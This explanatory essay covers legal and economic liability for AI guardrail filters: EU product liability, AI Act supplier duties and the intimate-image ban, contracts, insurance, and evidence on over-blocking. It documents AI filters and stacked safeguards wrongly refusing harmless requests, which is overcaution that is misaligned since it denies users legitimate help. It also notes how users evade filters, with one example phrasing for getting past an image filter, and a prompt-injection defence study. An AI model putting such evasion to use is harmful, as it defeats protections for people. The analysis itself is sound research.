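A low average error rate can be misleading if some users are trying to defeat the filter. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attack succeeds and λ is the least harm that a success causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5 percent of attacks succeed and each success causes €300,000 of harm, the expected loss is at least €1.50 per use, or €1.5 million over a million uses, even if the filter never fails an ordinary patient. Under the Directive, an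 attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the vendor of a defective filter owes an injured person.

Amer and colleagues argue that it is wrong to promise perfection or to use its impossibility as an excuse to avoid responsibility. They keep this ethical argument separate from their proofs. They recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of text specify a tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use and the assumed kind of attacker. They also want identifiable people to have the time, information and authority to challenge and repair the system.

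A court could compare a filter's performance with its published error rate. But the published rate alone could not settle whether the filter is defective, because a vendor could then protect itself by publishing a high one. The legal test would still be the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

### From a single miss to a false promise

Suppose the vendor tests its medication filter on 10,000 dangerous answers and the filter catches 9,950. The methotrexate answer resembles one of the 50 misses. If one smoke alarm in a good batch has a broken sensor, that alarm is defective even if the others work well. A filter is different because every customer on the same version and settings normally has identical software. The patient would therefore have to argue that the filter's design was unsafe, rather than that one copy was faulty.

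One miss is usually weak evidence that a filter's design is unsafe, but its weight depends on what the filter missed. Doctors and pharmacists have long known that taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly is dangerous. If a medication filter lets through text that plainly makes that error, a court might call it an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The case would be much weaker if the filter missed an unusual drug described in ambiguous slang.

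**A poor error rate** is better evidence, particularly if a rival's filter misses only 5 of the same 10,000 answers. The Directive does not allow a court to find a defect solely because a better product exists, but the rival's result would help show what level of safety people can expect. In America, it could be evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The court should also compare how often each filter wrongly blocks answers, because the rival's filter may simply be stricter.

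**A failure to update** can make a once-adequate filter defective, for example after a new weekly drug comes onto the market or users discover a phrasing that defeats the filter. The Directive does not oblige manufacturers to supply updates. But if the filter becomes unsafe because the vendor did not supply a necessary update within its control, the vendor cannot defend itself by proving that the filter was safe when sold. If the pharmacy runs its own copy and ignores an update the vendor offered, the vendor has a good defence and the pharmacy, as the assistant's manufacturer, may have to pay.

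**A misleading claim about performance** can raise the level of safety a court expects, because a product's presentation is part of the test. A vendor that advertises a filter as catching every dangerous dose will struggle to defend the 50 misses. A warning in the small print would not necessarily protect the vendor, since the recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the pharmacy dismissed a human checker because of the advertisement, the patient might also have a negligent undertaking claim in America. The Directive does not cover the pharmacy's own losses, such as lost customers and the price of a replacement filter, so the pharmacy would have to recover them under its contract or the law on misleading statements.

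## Duties under the EU AI Act and in contracts

Product liability determines who pays after somebody is hurt. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out what companies must do before they sell or use an AI system, and regulators can fine a company that doesn't comply even if its system has injured nobody.

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activities. Importers, distributors and manufacturers of products that contain AI also have duties. The Act has no separate role for guardrail intermediaries, so a company that filters, routes or monitors has to work out which roles, if any, apply to it.

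Under the Act, the pharmacy is both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, because it had the assistant built and offers it under its own name. The filter vendor is probably also a provider, since a classifier trained on examples is an AI system. If the vendor sold only a list of banned words that its staff had written, the list would not be an AI system and the vendor would simply be a supplier. A company whose gateway just forwards requests may have no role under the Act.

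A provider's heaviest duties, such as risk management, testing, record-keeping and monitoring after the sale, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for screening job applicants and sorting emergency patients. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under certain EU safety laws, as is the case for many medical devices. An assistant that repeats the medicine leaflet probably falls into neither category. If the pharmacy advertises the assistant as calculating doses for individual patients, it may well be a medical device.

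### How another company becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online text of the provision as amended in July 2026, lists three ways another company can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The company can put its own name or trademark on the system, make a substantial modification that leaves it high-risk, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

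The pharmacy would take the last route if it bought a general chatbot and turned it into a dosing device. The rule on substantial modifications is more likely to apply to a guardrail company. It covers changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that sorts emergency patients and pays a vendor to rewrite its answers in plainer language. If the rewriting drops the urgency ratings, that is probably a substantial modification, but Article 25 does not settle whether it was made by the vendor that wrote the software or the hospital that ordered it.

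Companies have only limited freedom to reallocate these duties by contract. Article 25 expressly allows it when a company rebrands a system, but has no such wording for when a company modifies a system or changes its purpose.

### What suppliers must hand over

The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, made this duty more specific by requiring the original provider to supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A chatbot maker that knew its product confused daily and weekly doses would have to tell the pharmacy.

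The original provider can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This protects a company that never wanted medical customers. But a pharmacy that overlooks the restriction may not get the list of failure modes, which it badly needs.

Filter vendors and gateways are more likely to fall under Article 25(4), which covers companies that supply an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system without becoming its provider. Hosted filters, routing and monitoring all fit that description. The supplier and the provider must make a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model terms for these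 agreements.

The July amendment added models to the list. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. Volunteers who publish a small toxicity classifier under such a licence therefore owe the pharmacy nothing under this rule. A company that charges for a hosted version of the same classifier probably cannot use the exemption, because it is selling a service. Some free safety classifiers are general-purpose language models that a developer has retrained for filtering. Whether the exemption covers them depends on whether they still count as general-purpose,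 which Article 25 does not specify.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed high-risk use, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and their safety components. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older assistant for years without the agreement that a new one would need.

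Under the amendment, breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) will carry the same maximum fine as failures to mark AI-generated output, which is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, which would be €240,000 for a filter vendor with a turnover of €8 million.

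The new penalty may not cover every company that must make the written agreement. It applies to "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a company with one of its listed roles. A vendor that sells an AI classifier has one of these roles, as the classifier's provider. A company that supplies only log storage or a list of banned words must also make the agreement, but it may not be an operator, in which case a regulator could not fine it for refusing.

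### Schnurr's list of disclosures

The Act specifies what the agreement must contain only in general terms, in Article 25(4). In June 2026, before lawmakers had adopted the amendments, Schnurr proposed what suppliers might have to share for each of the provider's duties. The table pairs some of his categories with examples from the pharmacy, assuming that its assistant is high-risk.

| Provider's duty | What a supplier may need to share | What the pharmacy might learn |
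|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Intended purpose, identified risks, safeguards, scope of testing | The filter has no category for wrong doses |
| Ensure accuracy | Average performance, how it varies, what makes it worse | The filter misses more in Polish than in German |
| Monitor after launch | Significant changes, new weaknesses, updates | A new version of the classifier starts on Monday |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents linked to the supplier's input, including at other customers | Patients of another pharmacy received the same wrong dose |
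| Keep records | Whether logs exist, and access to relevant ones | A refusal triggered the switch to the smaller model |

The disclosure about other customers may be the most valuable, because the pharmacy could not get that information by testing its own system. It is also the disclosure a vendor has the most reason to withhold.

Schnurr would let customers request only information necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and would make a supplier reveal more if its contribution strongly affects the system's risks. A vendor whose filter is the last check on medical answers would then disclose far more than one whose filter blocks swear words. Suppliers could publish general facts, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and send the most sensitive material, such as unfixed weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides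 no separate legal basis for sending material to a regulator or third party, since the supplier's duty is to help the provider.

Schnurr also argues that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4). The pharmacy would ask its gateway, which would then ask the model provider. This is practical because the pharmacy cannot make an agreement with a company it has never dealt with. But Schnurr admits that the Act specifies little about what the model provider owes the gateway. A gateway with little bargaining power might therefore have nothing to pass on to the pharmacy.

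Under his proposal, suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, as Article 25(2) already allows the original provider of a system to do. The exclusion would not protect a vendor that advertised its filter to hospitals or knowingly accepted its use there. Without this limit, every vendor could copy the exclusion into its terms and still sell to hospitals.

The amended text did not adopt either recommended restriction. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and these may settle how far suppliers' duties extend. Until then, a pharmacy and its vendor could sign an agreement in good faith and later learn that it left out something necessary, a mistake that the new fines make more expensive.

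*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which came out of Microsoft-funded research, would leave primary responsibility with the regulated user even if suppliers shared some of it. Article 25 does roughly this for high-risk systems. The pharmacy answers to the regulator for the whole assistant, and its suppliers must help it do so.

### When a filter is a safety component

A filter can itself become high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its failure or malfunction may endanger the health and safety of people or property, or if it has a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to them.

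Lawmakers narrowed the concept because they thought the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Parliament and Council add in a recital that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that a system does not gain a safety function just because somebody builds it into a regulated product.

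A medication filter that a vendor sells to catch dangerous doses plainly has a safety function, and a self-harm filter probably does too. An insult filter probably does not, even if a pharmacy relies on it to protect patients, because its maker never intended that use.

The test based on failure is harder to apply. When a filter misses the wrong methotrexate dose, the model has created the danger and the filter has only failed to remove it, so the vendor could argue that its software did not endanger anyone. That argument does not work for the man with paracetamol poisoning, because the filter's malfunction kept him from seeing advice to go to hospital. A filter could therefore count as a safety component because of what it wrongly blocks, whatever its maker calls it.

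A safety component is high-risk only if the product around it falls under one of the listed safety laws and needs an outside assessment because of risks to health and safety. Even a filter designed to prevent poisoning is not high-risk under this rule if the pharmacy's assistant is an ordinary information service. If the assistant is a medical device of the relevant class, the filter is high-risk, but Article 25(3) generally makes the device's manufacturer the filter's provider when the manufacturer sells both under its own name. The filter's vendor then has to supply information under Article 25(4) but does not have a provider's full set of duties.

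The classification also matters to patients, because breaking the rules for high-risk filters can trigger the presumption of defect in product liability law.

### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

One part of the amendment is already in force and mentions guardrails by name. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

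A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for either purpose. It can also break the ban with a general image tool if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification. In that case, the tool is lawful only if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse.

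Suppose a clothes shop offers a virtual fitting room under its own name, and customers upload photographs to see how a coat would look. The tool has a lawful purpose, but somebody could upload a colleague's photograph and ask it to remove the clothes. If the underlying model readily complies, the shop needs safeguards. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, runtime prompt guardrails, output filters, abuse detection and a way for victims to report images. The shop does not have to use all of them.

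Safeguards are reasonable if they suit the particular system, including how its provider distributes it. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, given known misuse and the tricks ordinary users can be expected to try. A prompt filter that blocks the word "undress" but passes a request for transparent fabric would probably be inadequate alone, because an output filter could catch the resulting picture. The Article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows safeguards that make it sufficiently unlikely. The recital's standard is more realistic because determined users will occasionally get past any filter, but a court may have to decide how much weight the recital deserves.

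A proposal in AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) would have limited the ban to systems with neither adequate safeguards nor corrective action after misuse. A provider with a poor filter could then have complied by responding well to complaints. The final text appears stricter, because the safeguards must both prevent misuse and correct it. That makes sense for this kind of harm, since deleting a picture from the shop's server does not remove the copies its user has already sent to colleagues.

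The test applies to the provider of the image system, which in the example is the shop, even if it rents the model from one company and the filter from another. The filter vendor does not offer a system that generates images, so the ban does not apply to its filter. A gateway that only forwards requests is also unlikely to be covered, but one that offers an image page under its own brand probably is. The shop also needs to check the models on its fallback list, because if an outage moves its customers to a model with no safeguards, its fitting room could become a prohibited system during the outage.

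Deployers, by contrast, break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photographer who retouches landscapes with a tool that has weak safeguards does not break the ban, and neither does someone who produces an intimate image by accident.

The filter vendor will still be affected, because the shop has to show that its safeguards work. The shop will want test results, prompt fixes when users find a new way around the filter, and records of what the filter blocked. Testing for child abuse material also raises a legal problem, because the material is criminal. Recital 13 accepts legitimate red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but only where national law provides a defence.

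National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers must already comply with a test for which the official guidance is not final.

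### What standard contracts promise

Contracts, rather than the AI Act or the product liability rules, determine how the pharmacy and its suppliers share business losses after an accident. The table compares the main terms that AWS and Microsoft offered ordinary business customers in 2025. Large customers can negotiate better ones, and both companies revise their terms often.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
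|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Supplies its services "as is" | Warrants that an online service will meet its service-level agreement, usually a promise about uptime |
| Liability cap | Fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded |
| Customer's duties | Assess risks and add human oversight, testing and other safeguards where AI makes consequential decisions | Test applications, provide human oversight and give users a way to report problems |
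| Logging | The customer must switch on the recording of prompts and answers | Microsoft may store some traffic to detect abuse; the customer arranges its own logs |

A warranty is a promise about what the customer is buying. An uptime warranty doesn't help a pharmacy whose filter ran all day but let a wrong dose through, and even a filter that blocked everything would satisfy it. The pharmacy would have to negotiate a separate accuracy warranty that specifies the test, the languages, and the acceptable rates of misses and wrongful blocks.

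The liability cap usually matters more than the warranty. Suppose the pharmacy pays its filter vendor €24,000 a year on similar terms and proves that the vendor broke a specific promise about dosing errors. The pharmacy has spent €90,000 on pharmacists to recheck old answers and lost €60,000 in profit while the assistant was shut down. The contract excludes lost profit and limits recovery for the rest to €24,000, so the pharmacy bears €126,000 of the €150,000 loss.

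Vendors have a fair reason to cap their liability. A filter that costs €24,000 a year may screen millions of answers, and the vendor cannot see how dangerous each customer's business is. Without a cap, it would have to charge low-risk customers, such as florists, for the risks of customers such as pharmacies. But a cap tied to fees also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent rare, expensive failures, because the vendor pays the same €24,000 whether its customer loses €30,000 or €3 million.

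Whether the pharmacy recovers even the capped amount can depend on the logging terms. If the pharmacy did not turn on recording of prompts and answers, it may be unable to show what the filter received. But recording them creates a store of patients' medical questions.

### Indemnities that depend on a filter

In September 2023 Microsoft announced an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim, for commercial customers of its Copilot assistants. Microsoft would defend them against copyright claims over the output and pay any resulting judgments or settlements, if they used the guardrails and content filters built into the products. It soon extended the promise to businesses that build their own applications on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

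Those businesses had to meet further conditions. By 2025 Microsoft generally required them to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, use filters against protected text and attempts to manipulate the model, and test for copied material. They had to keep a report of the tests and give it to Microsoft if a claim arose. AWS, Google and OpenAI have offered copyright indemnities with similar exclusions for customers who disable or ignore the filters.

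An indemnity that applies only if the customer keeps a safeguard on gives the customer a financial reason to do so, and the supplier doesn't have to inspect anyone in advance. The condition also keeps the supplier from paying for risks the customer chose to run.

But the protection is narrow. A copyright indemnity would pay nothing towards the methotrexate patient's claim, and a pharmacy could meet every condition and still have no check on medical advice. The conditions also discourage customers from correcting a filter that is too strict. A publisher whose assistant keeps refusing to quote out-of-copyright poems would risk losing cover for every later claim if it loosened the setting.

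Independent filter vendors also complain that if the indemnity requires the cloud company's own filter, a customer that prefers a rival's must run both or give up the protection. Running two filters costs more and tends to block more. An indemnity that accepted any filter with equivalent test results would be fairer to rivals, but the cloud company would have to judge software it does not control.

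### How insurers treat AI losses

A business's insurance may not cover the AI-related losses that its suppliers refuse to cover. Ordinary liability policies used to rarely mention AI, so a business could argue that they covered an injury caused by a chatbot's advice. Insurers have begun to remove that ambiguity. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

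The exclusions are optional, so two pharmacies with similar policies may have very different cover. A pharmacy should check whether its policy excludes injuries from AI-generated text and whether its professional cover treats the assistant's advice like a pharmacist's.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs badly. An insurer that assesses a system before covering it could charge lower premiums for good filters, as home insurers do for smoke alarms.

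AI is hard to insure partly because one fault can produce many claims at once. Insurers can cover house fires because large numbers of houses rarely burn in the same week. If hundreds of pharmacies rent the same classifier and an update stops it from recognising drug names, they may all have accidents within days. An insurer could limit its exposure by asking customers which companies supply their guardrails, but many customers do not know.

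### People whom the contract does not bind

The €24,000 cap limits only what the pharmacy can recover, so a patient owed €300,000 by the vendor can still claim the full amount. A disclaimer in the assistant's terms of use would not help the pharmacy much, because EU consumer law generally treats as unfair any term that excludes a business's liability for a customer's death or injury.

An indemnity only changes who bears the loss after the patient has been paid, and it is limited by what the company that gave it can pay. If a small vendor promises to reimburse the pharmacy in full but has €50,000 and no insurance, the pharmacy will bear most of a €300,000 claim. A pharmacy that asks for an unlimited indemnity should also ask for proof of insurance.

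Some contract terms that limit liability are unenforceable even between businesses. German law, for example, generally does not let a company use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, and courts in many American states refuse to enforce liability caps in similar cases. A cap might not protect a vendor that kept selling its medication filter after learning that it had stopped working.

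Contracts between companies do not bind regulators either. The shop with the virtual fitting room cannot avoid a fine by showing that its filter vendor had promised to block every intimate image, but the promise and the vendor's test results may help it prove that its safeguards were adequate. It could ask the vendor to reimburse the fine, but some countries do not enforce promises to do so, because a fine does not deter a company if somebody else pays it. A provider and a supplier covered by Article 25(4) also cannot agree to skip the written agreement it requires. As Schnurr points out, they can decide how to cooperate, but their arrangement must still enable the provider to comply with the Act.

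## Over-blocking: causes and evidence

Liability is meant to make companies more careful, but the cheapest way for a company that handles other people's words to reduce its legal risk is often to block more of them. If a message board is liable for defamatory posts, its operator may delete every accusation of corporate fraud, including the true ones. Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when a private intermediary suppresses someone else's speech to avoid liability for it.

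*Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) explains why fear of a lawsuit tends to make intermediaries suppress more speech than speakers themselves would hold back. An employee who exposes a fraud on a message board may want to warn others, build a reputation or take revenge. The board's operator gets none of those benefits, and its advertising revenue hardly depends on any single post. The operator also has less evidence than the employee, who saw the documents, and only a few minutes to assess a stranger's claim. Even a hopeless lawsuit costs money to defend. Some of the posts most valuable to society, such as true reports of wrongdoing, are therefore the riskiest to carry.

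The employee could in theory pay the operator to take the risk, but Wu points out that the two can hardly bargain over every post, and that someone willing to be sued may have no money to offer.

Wu does not think this justifies immunity for everyone. A company that is itself the speaker should face a speaker's liability. The argument also fails where the duty is the intermediary's own, as when an internet provider promises to scan a customer's email for viruses and doesn't. By that reasoning, a vendor that promised to catch dangerous doses deserves no immunity from a claim that it broke its promise, though it may still respond by making its filter too strict.

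### The firm's choice and society's choice

A simple formula shows when a firm will block too much. Let p be the probability that a piece of material is harmful, H the firm's liability for a miss, B its private gain from passing the material, and L its liability for a wrongful block. If the firm passes the material, it gains B and expects to pay pH. If it blocks, it expects to pay (1 − p)L. It therefore blocks when

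pH > B + (1 − p)L

Society's choice depends on different amounts. Let h be the harm that harmful material causes to everyone, and v the value of the material if it is harmless. Society should block when

ph > (1 − p)v

Suppose a wrong answer about a medicine would cause €300,000 of harm, and a harmless answer is worth €30 to the patient because it saves her a trip. The filter vendor earns 3 cents for each answer it passes. The law makes it pay €300,000 if it passes the wrong answer and nothing if it blocks a harmless one.

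If the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is €3 and the expected value of harmless use is almost €30, so society is better off if the answer is let through. The vendor blocks it because it weighs the same €3 against the 3 cents it gains from letting the answer through. The table shows how other rules would change the vendor's decision.

| Rule | Blocks when the risk is above | Answer with a risk of 1 in 100,000 | Answer with a risk of 1 in 2,000 |
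|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | about 1 in 10,000 | Pass | Block |
| €300,000 for a miss, nothing for a wrongful block | 1 in 10 million | Block | Block |
| €300,000 for a miss, €5 for a wrongful block | about 1 in 60,000 | Pass | Block |
| €300,000 for a miss, €29.97 for a wrongful block | about 1 in 10,000 | Pass | Block |
| Liability for a miss capped at €300 | 1 in 10,000 | Pass | Block |
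| Liability for a miss capped at €30 | 1 in 1,000 | Pass | Pass |

Raising L makes blocking less attractive to the vendor. When L is €5, the vendor passes the answer in the example but still blocks one with a risk of 1 in 20,000, even though passing it would be better for society. The vendor makes the right choice once it must pay about what the patient loses from a wrongful block, minus the 3 cents the vendor itself gives up.

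Capping H can produce the same threshold more simply, but a cap of €300 leaves an injured patient €299,700 short and gives the vendor little reason to build a more accurate filter. A cap of €30 makes the vendor too lax. It would pass an answer with a risk of 1 in 2,000, because it would expect to pay 1.5 cents and earn 3 cents, while the expected harm to society would be €150.

When L is zero and the possible harm is much larger than the value of an answer, the firm therefore over-blocks only if it bears a larger share of the harm than it receives of the benefit. In the example, it bears all of the harm and receives a thousandth of the benefit, so it over-blocks. If only one victim in 10,000 sued successfully, the firm's expected liability for a miss would fall to €30 and it would block too little.

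Answers also vary in value far more than the vendor's 3 cents suggests. For the man with paracetamol poisoning, being told to go to hospital might be worth as much as €300,000. At that value, the best choice for society is to let the answer through unless it is more likely to be harmful than harmless. A filter that has only his words to go on cannot determine what the answer is worth to him. The vendor's legal incentive to try varies by jurisdiction, because American law may protect it from his claim while European product liability law may not.

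### Several filters in a row

Many services run more than one filter and let any of them block a request. If three independent filters each wrongly block 2 percent of good requests, together they block 5.9 percent (1 − 0.98³). Services accept this increase because misses fall much faster. If each filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests, all three miss only 0.1 percent.

That calculation assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that examine the same input. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

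m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two filters each miss 10 percent, together they miss 1 percent when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. The second filter still helps, but much less than its buyer probably expected.

When filters' wrongful blocks are correlated, adding a filter causes less extra over-blocking, because the filters stop many of the same good requests. Two filters that each wrongly block 2 percent of good requests together block about 4 percent if their errors are independent, and about 3 percent if the correlation is 0.5. If both are the same rented classifier with the same settings, the second adds no wrongful blocks, but it doesn't improve safety.

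AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail together, and the study didn't test them as filters. The results are still a reason to test two filters together before paying for both.

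Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an old, small model and gave it 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. Individually, the safeguards left 8 to 39 percent of the requests unanswered, and the 8 percent was the model's own refusal rate. In total, 60 percent of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The total would have been 81 percent if the errors had been independent, but the refusals overlapped.

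But when all seven safeguards ran together, the system refused 83 percent of the borderline prompts used in the test. Two of the safeguards change what the model sees, one by adding instructions and the other by scrambling characters, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Because the test used only borderline prompts and a weak model, the 83 percent figure does not indicate how often commercial services refuse. The test does show that a company cannot calculate how often a system will wrongly refuse by testing its parts separately.

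Stacking filters increases wrongful blocks when each filter can block on its own, but a later filter can instead review what an earlier one flagged. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a system that looks for hidden instructions in the data that AI agents exchange with their tools. On 5,000 records, the system's first set of rules would have wrongly flagged 52.66 percent of the harmless ones. Later stages cleared most of those flags, cutting the rate to 11.70 percent, while the share of attacks detected rose from 83.53 to 94.77 percent.

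### Copyright notices

The notice-and-takedown procedure in American copyright law has produced the best-documented evidence of how platforms behave under threat of liability. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports on a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million that copyright owners and their agents made in six months of 2013. The researchers and a team of law students examined the sample by hand.

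*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* found that 28.4 percent of the copyright takedown requests it examined were questionable, for example because they did not clearly identify the work or because the use might have been lawful. About one in 25 requests targeted material that was plainly not the work in question. In one case, a British music trade body trying to remove a song by the singer Usher reported a film called *House of Usher*.

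A questionable request does not always lead to a wrongful removal, since the recipient can refuse it. The sample is also weak evidence about other companies, because Google received 99.4 percent of the notices in the archive. However, the researchers probably undercounted errors, because in about a quarter of cases they could no longer see the material and assumed that the sender was right unless other information suggested a mistake. Google helped fund the study but did not review it before publication.

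In the researchers' surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen services and notice senders, most services reported removing material when they were unsure, and they attributed this to fear of liability. Four removed everything they received a notice about. One said its staff would search up to six times for material that a notice described badly, because it feared statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss.

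Services with loyal users and a manageable number of notices were more willing to resist. One service sometimes asked senders to withdraw notices against uses that looked lawful, but if a sender insisted, the service removed the item. These accounts are direct evidence that liability causes removals, but they come from companies that benefit from blaming the law, and they do not show how many lawful items were removed.

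### Germany's NetzDG

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required big social networks to delete obviously unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. A company that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to €50 million. Platforms that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish regular reports, which Heldt (2019) analysed in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law.

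The early reports do not support critics' prediction that the networks would delete almost anything somebody complained about. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the platforms rejected a large majority of complaints, and Twitter acted on about 11 percent. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for faster removal of extremist material, found that Google and Twitter rejected almost four fifths of complaints. In February 2020 it flagged videos it considered illegal, and YouTube blocked or deleted 35 percent of them, sometimes taking down one copy of a video and leaving up an identical one.

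The reports may omit some removals that the law caused. The same group noted that a company avoids the risk of heavy liability under the NetzDG if it deletes a post under its own house rules. A platform could therefore have tightened those rules because of the law while rejecting most of the NetzDG complaints it received.

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) collected comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden, and assessed whether those that later disappeared had been legal. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the platform and country, according to the researchers' summary in Tech Policy Press, *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*.

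The share was highest in Germany, at about 99 percent, but it was also about 95 percent in Sweden, which had no law comparable to the NetzDG. The higher German figure is consistent with the NetzDG having caused over-removal. But platforms delete lawful spam and insults everywhere because users and advertisers dislike them, and some comments disappear because their author or the page's owner removed them.

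The figure also does not measure how much lawful speech stayed up. Suppose a page receives 10,000 lawful comments and 10 illegal ones, and the platform deletes all the illegal comments and 1 percent of the lawful ones. Lawful comments then make up 91 percent of the deletions, although 99 percent of lawful comments remain.

### FOSTA

The clearest reaction to a new liability came in the United States in 2018. A law known as FOSTA removed Section 230's protection against some sex-trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. On 23 March, days after Congress passed the bill, the classifieds site Craigslist closed its whole American personals section, which also carried ordinary dating advertisements, saying it could not take the legal risk.

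Both the timing and the company's explanation point to liability as the cause. The formula also fits. Craigslist did not charge for personal advertisements, so its B was close to zero and even a small rise in pH was enough to outweigh it. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* reports that many other companies shut or restricted services, including some that had little or nothing to do with the law's target.

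Goldman's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* describes a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that advertising for commercial sex soon recovered after the closures and spread across more sites, most of them offshore. The study compared cities that had relied heavily on Craigslist and Backpage with cities that had not, and found no effect on arrests for prostitution or violence against women. Federal authorities had seized Backpage before FOSTA became law, so the study measures the effects of large sites closing, whatever the cause.

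Other researchers found a possible benefit. On two escort review sites, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to other groups, which suggests that minors may have become harder to sell online.

The closures also removed information that protected people. The Daily Dot describes a survey of online sex workers by Blunt and Wolf in which 21 percent said they had lost access to resources they used to reduce harm. Such resources include shared lists of violent clients. The survey relied on self-reports, and people whom the law had hurt may have been more willing to answer. But the loss is an example of a large benefit (v) that the company deciding whether to close a service never receives.

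### How often AI filters block harmless requests

Researchers measured wrongful blocks by AI filters many times in 2025 and 2026. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the test most relevant to the pharmacy in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They gave four filters 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones from a question bank for American medical licensing exams.

| Filter | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
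|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 1,085 of 1,100 (98.6%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B (IBM) | 1,063 of 1,100 (96.6%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 1,044 of 1,100 (94.9%) | 53 of 1,000 (5.3%) |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 506 of 1,100 (46.0%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |

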